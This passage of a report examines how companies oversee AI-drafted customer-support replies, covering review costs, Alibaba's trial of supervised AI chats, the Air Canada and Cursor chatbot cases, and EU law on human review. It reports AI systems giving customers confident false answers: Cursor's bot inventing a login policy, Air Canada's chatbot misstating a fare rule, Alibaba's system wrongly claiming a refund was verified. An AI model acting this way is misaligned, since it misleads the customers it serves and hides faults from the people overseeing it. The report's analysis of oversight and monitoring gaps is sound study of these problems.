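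At Citizens Advice, supervisors approved every answer the assistant suggested. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began to consider letting experienced advisers do so. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice defended the supervisor's role as a crucial safeguard, but said that the charity planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. By September 2026, more than 40 offices were using the assistant, and i.AI's *Building better frontline services* described human checks as happening "when needed". That wording suggests that supervisors no longer approve every answer.

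### Reviewing a sample of replies

A company can also have reviewers examine a sample of replies after agents have sent them. This is too late to protect most of the customers affected, but it shows how many errors agents miss and gives them a reason to check.

A slower review can find errors that a court has missed. Worledge and colleagues had trained law students review 188 cases in which the court had already granted a default judgment. The students took an average of 14 minutes per case, more than three times as long as court staff. They found that 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first.

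The reviewers made mistakes too. On five of the seven requirements, pairs of reviewers following the same detailed guidelines agreed in only 88 to 97% of cases, so the researchers used the majority view of three reviewers. When errors are rare, reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the measured error rate. Suppose that 2% of an agent's replies are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 90% of those but also marks 3% of the correct replies as wrong. The reviewer will report an error rate of 4.7%, more than twice the true figure, and most of the replies marked wrong will be correct.

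If a reviewer spends five minutes on one reply in every 100, review takes an average of three seconds per reply sent and costs just over 1p. This doesn't affect handle time, because the agent has already finished. But sampling so few replies gives agents only a weak financial reason to check. In the earlier example of agents paid per chat, with 5% of suggestions wrong, an agent would have to lose £6.25 for each error that gets through for checking to be worth the time. If reviewers see one reply in 100, the penalty for each error they find would have to be £625. If they see one in two, it would have to be £12.50, but a company could afford to review that many only for a small group of important replies. It would also be fairer to reward accuracy than to fine agents for mistakes that a reviewer may have imagined.

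### Screening replies automatically

Software can check every reply before the agent sends it. For example, it could compare the refund date in Maria's draft with the payment record and warn the agent if they differ. How much this helps depends on the errors it misses and the false alarms it raises.

Medguard, another i.AI project, searched real patient records for unsafe prescriptions. *Building better frontline services* reports that it detected all the known problems in 277 cases that experts had reviewed, but raised false alarms for 17% of patients. It identified every relevant issue and also recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. It failed mainly in reasoning about the patient's circumstances rather than in medical knowledge. Software that checks replies may likewise state the refund policy correctly but misapply it to a particular customer.

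Even so, a screen with many false alarms could save agents a lot of time. Suppose it flags every wrong suggestion and 17% of the right ones, and agents give only the flagged suggestions the 45-second check, which finds 60% of errors.

| Suggestions that are wrong | Suggestions flagged | Flags that are correct | Checking cost per reply | Saving from errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 1 in 4 | 4p | 30p |
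| 1% | 18% | 1 in 18 | 3p | 6p |

The screen would make checking worthwhile even at a 1% error rate, because agents would not have to check 82% of replies. But agents who see 17 false alarms for every real one may start dismissing every alarm. In practice the screen would also miss some errors, as even the best language model did when Laskar and colleagues tested it on help articles.

Companies can combine human and automated review. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, a public chatbot that answers questions from government guidance, uses both subject experts and automated tools to assess its answers. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy score has risen from an early 76% to 90%. No agent checks these answers before the public sees them, so the score measures the accuracy of the software alone. It also doesn't show how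 often the automated tools misjudge an answer. A company that relies on such tools would need experts to keep rechecking some of the answers the tools pass.

### Fitting the checks into a handle-time target

The slower measures are affordable only if agents use them selectively. The table shows how much each measure costs in agents' time. The time for written reasons comes from an experiment, but the other times are assumptions.

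| Measure | Time per checked reply | Cost per reply if used on all | Cost per reply if used on one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 22 seconds | 9p | 0.9p |
| Question about assumptions | 15 seconds | 6p | 0.6p |
| Opening a citation | 10 seconds | 4p | 0.4p |
| Supervisor's approval | 60 seconds | 25p | 2.5p |

A supervisor's time would normally cost more than £15 an hour, and the figure doesn't include the customer's wait. In a chat with ten suggested replies, writing a reason for each would add 220 seconds, almost half the length of an average Taobao chat. Writing a reason only for the one reply that promises money would add 22 seconds, or about 5%.

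Different replies call for different measures. Software can compare the amount and date in a refund promise with a record, so an automated screen followed by a required look at that record would suit refund promises well. A reply about someone's legal rights may depend on circumstances that no single record contains, so a few minutes of a supervisor's time are easier to justify. Pearson noted that having supervisors validate replies also keeps Caddy within the accreditation rules for immigration advice. For questions about safety, an approved procedure may be better than any generated draft, with a supervisor available if the procedure doesn't fit.

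The category of replies that get extra checks has to be narrow. About 77% of Alibaba's chats concerned refunds, so extra checks on every refund chat would save little time compared with checking everything. A rule that applied only when a draft stated an amount, a date or a decision would cover far fewer replies. The rule should also take the customer's message into account. If a customer mentions that a charger smelled of burning and the draft offers only a refund, a rule based on the draft alone won't trigger a safety check.

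Whichever replies a company selects for checking, it would do well to exclude the time spent checking them from its handle-time target. If that time counts against agents, they will learn to write a reason in 3 seconds instead of 22.

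## Oversight without approving each reply: a field trial, public failures and the law

In most arrangements described so far, an agent sees the reply before the customer does. Some companies now let the system send its own replies while an agent supervises the conversation and takes over if it goes badly. This saves the time agents would spend approving sound replies, but they can correct a wrong reply only after the customer has received it.

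An agent supervising a chat can ignore it until something goes wrong, whereas approving a draft requires at least a click. Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of ten-reply chats contain at least one error, and at 5% about 40% do.

### How much support work runs without an agent

Airbnb says about 40% of its support issues in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a human agent stepping in, as reported in 凤凰网's *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026). The share was 33% in the previous quarter, according to analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). Support cost per booking was 17% lower than a year earlier, and the analysts credit AI with most of the saving.

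Airbnb counts these issues as resolved, but depending on how it counts, the 40% could include customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer. The share could also be very different at a bank or a telephone helpline.

Evidence from a wider range of companies is older and doesn't single out customer service. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. They collected data between April and November 2025 and analysed 86 systems in use or on trial. About 40% of the systems mainly served customers or other outsiders, and 52% served the company's employees. In 68% of cases, the system took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

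Ten steps may cover only a few replies, because a system might look up an order, read a rule and calculate a refund before it writes anything. In interviews with 20 teams, Pan and colleagues heard that even systems for outside users typically supported human experts, who made the final check. But teams building voice systems needed software that answered at the speed of conversation, which leaves little time for a person to approve each reply.

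### Alibaba's supervised chats

The best evidence on supervision comes from a randomised trial that Alibaba ran in text chat on Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024, six months after its trial of suggested replies. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* covers 647 agents and 680,676 chats from the trial and the two weeks before it. Alibaba assigned 302 agents to supervise the new system and 345 to continue working without it.

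The system used a large language model to run whole conversations. It worked out the likely problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions, and then applied the company's standard procedures. Alibaba gave it only standardised problems, such as common questions about payments and promotions, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Agents in both groups handled the rest themselves.

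Each chat the system ran had a designated agent, who could watch it on a separate screen and take over at any time. Two programs also monitored the chat, one for signs of frustration in the customer's language and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the system could handle. If either program detected a problem, it passed the chat to the agent, who had to finish it.

Agents had little financial reason to step in early. Alibaba paid them for each eligible chat whether they or the system completed it, so an agent who took over a doubtful chat did more work for the same money. The description of their pay includes a quality bonus for other chats but not for these.

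The average results were mixed:

| Chats | Duration | Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the system | −16.8% | −0.412 | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Handled by agents | −1.8% | +0.091 | +0.2 points, not significant |
| All | −3.2% | +0.055, not significant | +0.3 points, not significant |

The changes in duration are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small, so the fall given as 16.8% is about 15.5%.

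The system may well have left somewhat more problems unsolved, although the rise in repeat contacts was not statistically significant when the researchers grouped the data by day. For eligible chats, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of about 5. When they grouped the data by hour instead, the estimate was almost the same, a rise of 2.5 points, but it was statistically significant.

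### What the monitoring programs could miss

In one transcript, a customer who had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598 sent a screenshot. The system replied that it had verified the refund and found no issue. An agent then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest of the money. The customer got the correct answer only because the conversation continued after the wrong one.

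This customer stayed calm, and none of their messages scored above 2 on a five-point scale of negative feeling, where 1 is neutral. A program that looks for frustration could easily miss a case like this. So could one that looks for a change of subject, because the customer asked about the same refund throughout. Neither program compared the system's statements with the payment record.

If a customer believed a wrong answer, the programs had nothing to detect, so the agent could catch the error only by reading the chat and opening the order record unprompted. The trial did not measure how often agents looked at the chats they supervised, or how many of the system's replies were wrong.

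### Three reasons for taking over

Agents took over 65% of the supervised chats in the analysis, and the system finished the rest alone. The researchers sorted the chats by what had prompted the takeover and compared each set with similar chats that agents in the trial's other group had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration as reported | Duration as a true percentage | Rating | Repeat contacts, percentage points |
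|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request exceeded the system's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The monitoring program detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 |
| The agent chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2, marginal |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.858 | No clear change |

When a request exceeded the system's abilities, agents took longer than they would have without the system, but their customers were just as satisfied and came back no more often. This is a good result for a handover, although the customer has already spent time with the system and the agent has to read their exchange before continuing.

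Chats that reached an agent because of frustration did worst on every measure, but they were only 8.6% of the total, so they account for less than a fifth of the fall in ratings. About two-thirds of the fall came from chats in which no agent took over. Customers in those chats returned no more often than customers served by agents, so the researchers attribute the low ratings to the system's style of communication rather than a failure to solve problems. Some customers may also have rated the system lower because they wanted to talk to a person.

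A company that watches only for angry customers would therefore miss most of the dissatisfaction. But these chats show no measurable rise in repeat contacts, so the low ratings are not good evidence of wrong answers.

#### How the researchers matched the chats

Agents and monitoring programs pick out difficult conversations for takeover, so comparing takeovers directly with ordinary chats would be unfair. The researchers instead looked for pairs of chats that had started in the same way. They used facts such as the type of problem, the customer's history and the agent's past performance to estimate how likely each chat was to belong to the supervised group. They then paired each supervised chat with the closest chat from the other group and discarded those without a good match, which left 11,069 pairs.

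They also used a language model to score the customer's first message for frustration and urgency. Two research assistants who didn't know the model's scores labelled samples of 500 messages. Their labels matched the model's in 91% of cases for frustration and in all cases for urgency. The pairs therefore began with customers in similar moods.

Matching chats on how they start doesn't remove the effect of what happens later. Suppose two customers each open with a polite question about a missing refund. The first has a simple case, but the second soon learns that the refund went to a card she cancelled, and becomes angry. If the system handled the second customer, her chat would count as frustrated and could easily be matched with one like the first customer's. But she might have given a human agent a low rating too.

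A fair comparison would require knowing which of the chats handled by agents would have gone badly if the system had run them, and nobody can observe that. Some of the fall of 0.928 points therefore probably reflects harder cases, but the trial can't show how much. The chats in which nobody took over are biased in the other direction, because they went smoothly enough to set off no alarm. Customers still rated them much lower than the matched chats, which makes the finding about ratings more convincing. The same bias makes the lack of a rise in repeat contacts less convincing.

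The overall comparison between the two groups of agents doesn't have this problem, because it includes every eligible chat, however it turned out. The fall of 0.412 points is therefore the most reliable estimate of the system's effect on ratings.

### Does it help to step in sooner?

Frustration usually triggered a takeover late in the chat, after the customer's mood had been worsening for some time. Technical limits and agents' own decisions led to takeovers much earlier. From the averages, the system seems to have exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages with frustrated customers before an agent took over, compared with three or four in the other cases.

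The researchers argue that timing explains much of the difference in results. They think agents who take over a chat with an already angry customer believe they can't save it and make less effort. Agents sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over such chats, compared with about 10 in other takeovers. They also asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took less initiative, according to scores from a language model. They showed just as much empathy.

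These differences are real but mostly small. Agents replied after an average of 21 seconds to frustrated customers and 20 seconds to customers with technical problems, which doesn't suggest they were giving up. They might also write less because a customer seven rounds into a conversation has already explained the problem, or because an angry customer ends the chat sooner.

The argument for stepping in early rests mainly on the chats that agents took over by choice. Ratings for these chats fell by 0.524 points instead of 0.928, but the difference could be due to chance or to the mix of cases. Alibaba did not record why agents stepped in, and the researchers found both technical and emotional reasons in the transcripts. If 56% of these chats involved frustration and the rest were technical, the average rating would fall by about 0.52 points even if stepping in early had no benefit.

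Repeat contacts are better evidence. They rose by 6 points in the frustrated chats and fell by about 3 in the chats that agents chose to take over, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The same mix of cases would have produced a rise of 3 to 4 points. Stepping in early may help solve the customer's problem, but agents may also have picked the chats they thought they could resolve.

Alibaba could test this directly by randomly varying how much frustration sets off an alarm. A more sensitive alarm would bring agents in earlier, but it would also interrupt them for customers who were only mildly annoyed.

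### The benefit to other customers

Agents who supervised the system gave better service in the chats they handled themselves. Those chats became slightly shorter, and ratings rose by 0.091 points. The agents switched away from each one less often and spent about six seconds less in other chats. They had as many chats open as before, but the chats run by the system needed little typing.

The gain was small for each customer but spread over 94% of chats, so the average rating across all chats did not fall. If both effects stayed the same size, however, the average would start to fall once the system handled more than about 18% of chats, and Airbnb's already handles more than twice that share.

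However, the effects would probably change. If more of their work were automated, agents would have more attention to spare, but their remaining chats would be harder. Newer models may also annoy customers less than Alibaba's did in 2024. The trial lasted 17 days, and Alibaba gave the system to all its agents the day after the trial ended.

The researchers suggest that a company could instead employ specialists who only supervise. These specialists might notice trouble sooner, but other agents would lose their lighter load. The specialists would also spend their days with customers the system had already upset, and could gradually forget how to handle a case from the start.

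### Air Canada's bereavement fares

In two well-known cases, a wrong reply reached the customer without any human check. The first involved a chatbot on Air Canada's website and led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction on 17 November, within the 90 days.

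Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, saying that customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another.

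The tribunal upheld the claim as negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

The ruling makes the company pay for the error, which gives it a reason to check what its software tells customers, but it does not require a person to approve each reply. An airline could also show reasonable care by testing the chatbot against the airline's policies, although the tribunal did not discuss what would have been enough. Small-claims rulings like this one don't bind other courts, so other customers can't assume the same result.

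An Air Canada representative also had a chance to prevent the misunderstanding. Moffatt phoned the airline on 11 November to ask how large the discount would be, and the representative said it would be about $380 for each flight. There was no evidence that the two discussed applying after travel. Human contact helps to catch a system's errors only if the person sees them, and the representative had no obvious reason to raise the subject without knowing what the chatbot had written.

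Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the case isn't clear evidence about language models. The reply could have been a prepared answer that nobody had updated. If so, every customer who asked the same question would have got the same wrong answer, whereas one agent's mistake usually affects only that agent's customers.

### Cursor's invented policy

The second case took place by email in April 2025. Some users of Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between computers, and wrote to ask why. According to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an AI signing as "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist.

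Users discussed the email on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then apologised. "Hey! We have no such policy," he wrote, and explained that the answer had come from an AI support bot. He later traced the problem to a fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. The company fixed the fault and refunded the user who had raised it. Truell's statements appear in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report by The Register.

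The false answer presented a software fault as a deliberate rule, so a customer who believed it had no reason to report the fault again. The company learned of the problem because some users doubted the answer and compared their experiences in public.

An agent could have checked the email before it went out, and the delay would have mattered little because people who email support don't expect an answer within seconds. But the agent might have missed the error. The invented policy explained exactly what the customer was seeing, and a new agent who had never heard of it might have assumed it was recent. To catch the error, the agent would have had to look for the policy and conclude from its absence that it didn't exist, which is harder than comparing a refund date with a record.

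Truell said that Anysphere used "AI-assisted responses as the first filter for email support" and now labelled them clearly. Customers who see a label know to be careful, but they have to check the reply themselves, and most can't look up a company's internal policies.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires the number of wrong replies and the total number of replies, and neither case provides them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists three press reports about Cursor under *Incident 1039*, none of which records how many emails the system sent. If it sent 100 wrong replies, it was a bad system if the total was 1,000 but probably more accurate than most agents if the total was a million.

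The errors that become public are also unusual. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for more than a year over a few hundred dollars, and Cursor's customers were programmers active on public forums.

Suppose one wrong reply in 10,000 leads to a news story. A company that sent 10 wrong replies a day would then appear in the news about once every three years, and one that sent 1,000 would appear about every ten days. But the first company could still have the higher error rate if it sent far fewer replies in total.

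Such cases also cannot show whether approval by agents would have worked better. When an agent sends a customer a wrong suggested reply, it looks like an ordinary human mistake, and reporters are unlikely to hear that software wrote it.

### What counts as human review in European data protection law

Unlike the ruling and the apology, European law goes some way towards setting a general standard for human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a company makes solely by automated processing of personal data. The right covers only decisions that have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

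Under the article's three exceptions, a company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person bring in a human, explain their side and contest the decision. It can therefore meet the requirement by providing a review afterwards, without having an agent approve every decision in advance.

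Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture to take a decision out of the article's scope. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An agent who clicks on a recommended refusal after seven seconds, without opening the customer's record, would have trouble meeting that standard. So would an agent who studies the record carefully but isn't allowed to depart from the recommendation.

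In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. By the same reasoning, if agents almost always follow a system's advice to refuse someone credit, the advice may already count as the decision, even if an agent gives the final approval.

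Most support replies fall well below this threshold. Telling Maria when her refund will arrive is not a decision about her, and refusing to refund £5 of postage would rarely affect her significantly. The table shows how the law, including the EU's AI Act, probably applies to some common support decisions, though the facts of a case can change the answer.

| What the system does | GDPR Article 22 | High-risk under the AI Act |
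|---|---|---|
| States a delivery or refund date | Outside | No |
| Refuses a small refund | Usually outside | No |
| Cancels a customer's contract | Probably inside | Usually no |
| Refuses a consumer a loan after assessing creditworthiness | Inside | Yes |
| Rejects a claim on home insurance | Inside if the effect is significant | Usually no |
| Decides whether someone can have a public benefit | Inside | Yes |

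In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to clarify that a company may automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. Britain has already replaced its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

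Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

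Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, given the evidence that instructions alone don't prevent it. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An agent with four chats open and a strict handle-time target might reasonably claim to lack that support. But neither article sets a minimum time for a check or a share of errors that overseers must catch. For most systems, neither requires a person to approve each output, so live supervision like Alibaba's could in principle comply.

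The larger limitation is that Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. An ordinary shopping or travel chatbot is not high-risk, so the article would not have applied to the Air Canada chatbot's answers about bereavement fares or to Cursor's emails. It covers support work mainly when the system assesses creditworthiness, prices life or health insurance, or judges whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits.

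Call-centre software can also be high-risk under the Act if it monitors and evaluates workers' performance, or if it infers emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice. A program that judges a caller's mood from tone of voice could be high-risk, but one that looks for angry words in a text chat would not fall under the emotion category. The Act prohibits using software to infer agents' emotions from their voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

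Under the Act as adopted, Article 14 would apply to the uses in this list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date.

A separate duty, in Article 50, covers much more of customer service. People who deal directly with an AI system must be told so unless it is obvious. The original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date. An email system that signs its replies "Sam" would have to disclose that it is AI, but the company could still send those replies without anyone reading them first.
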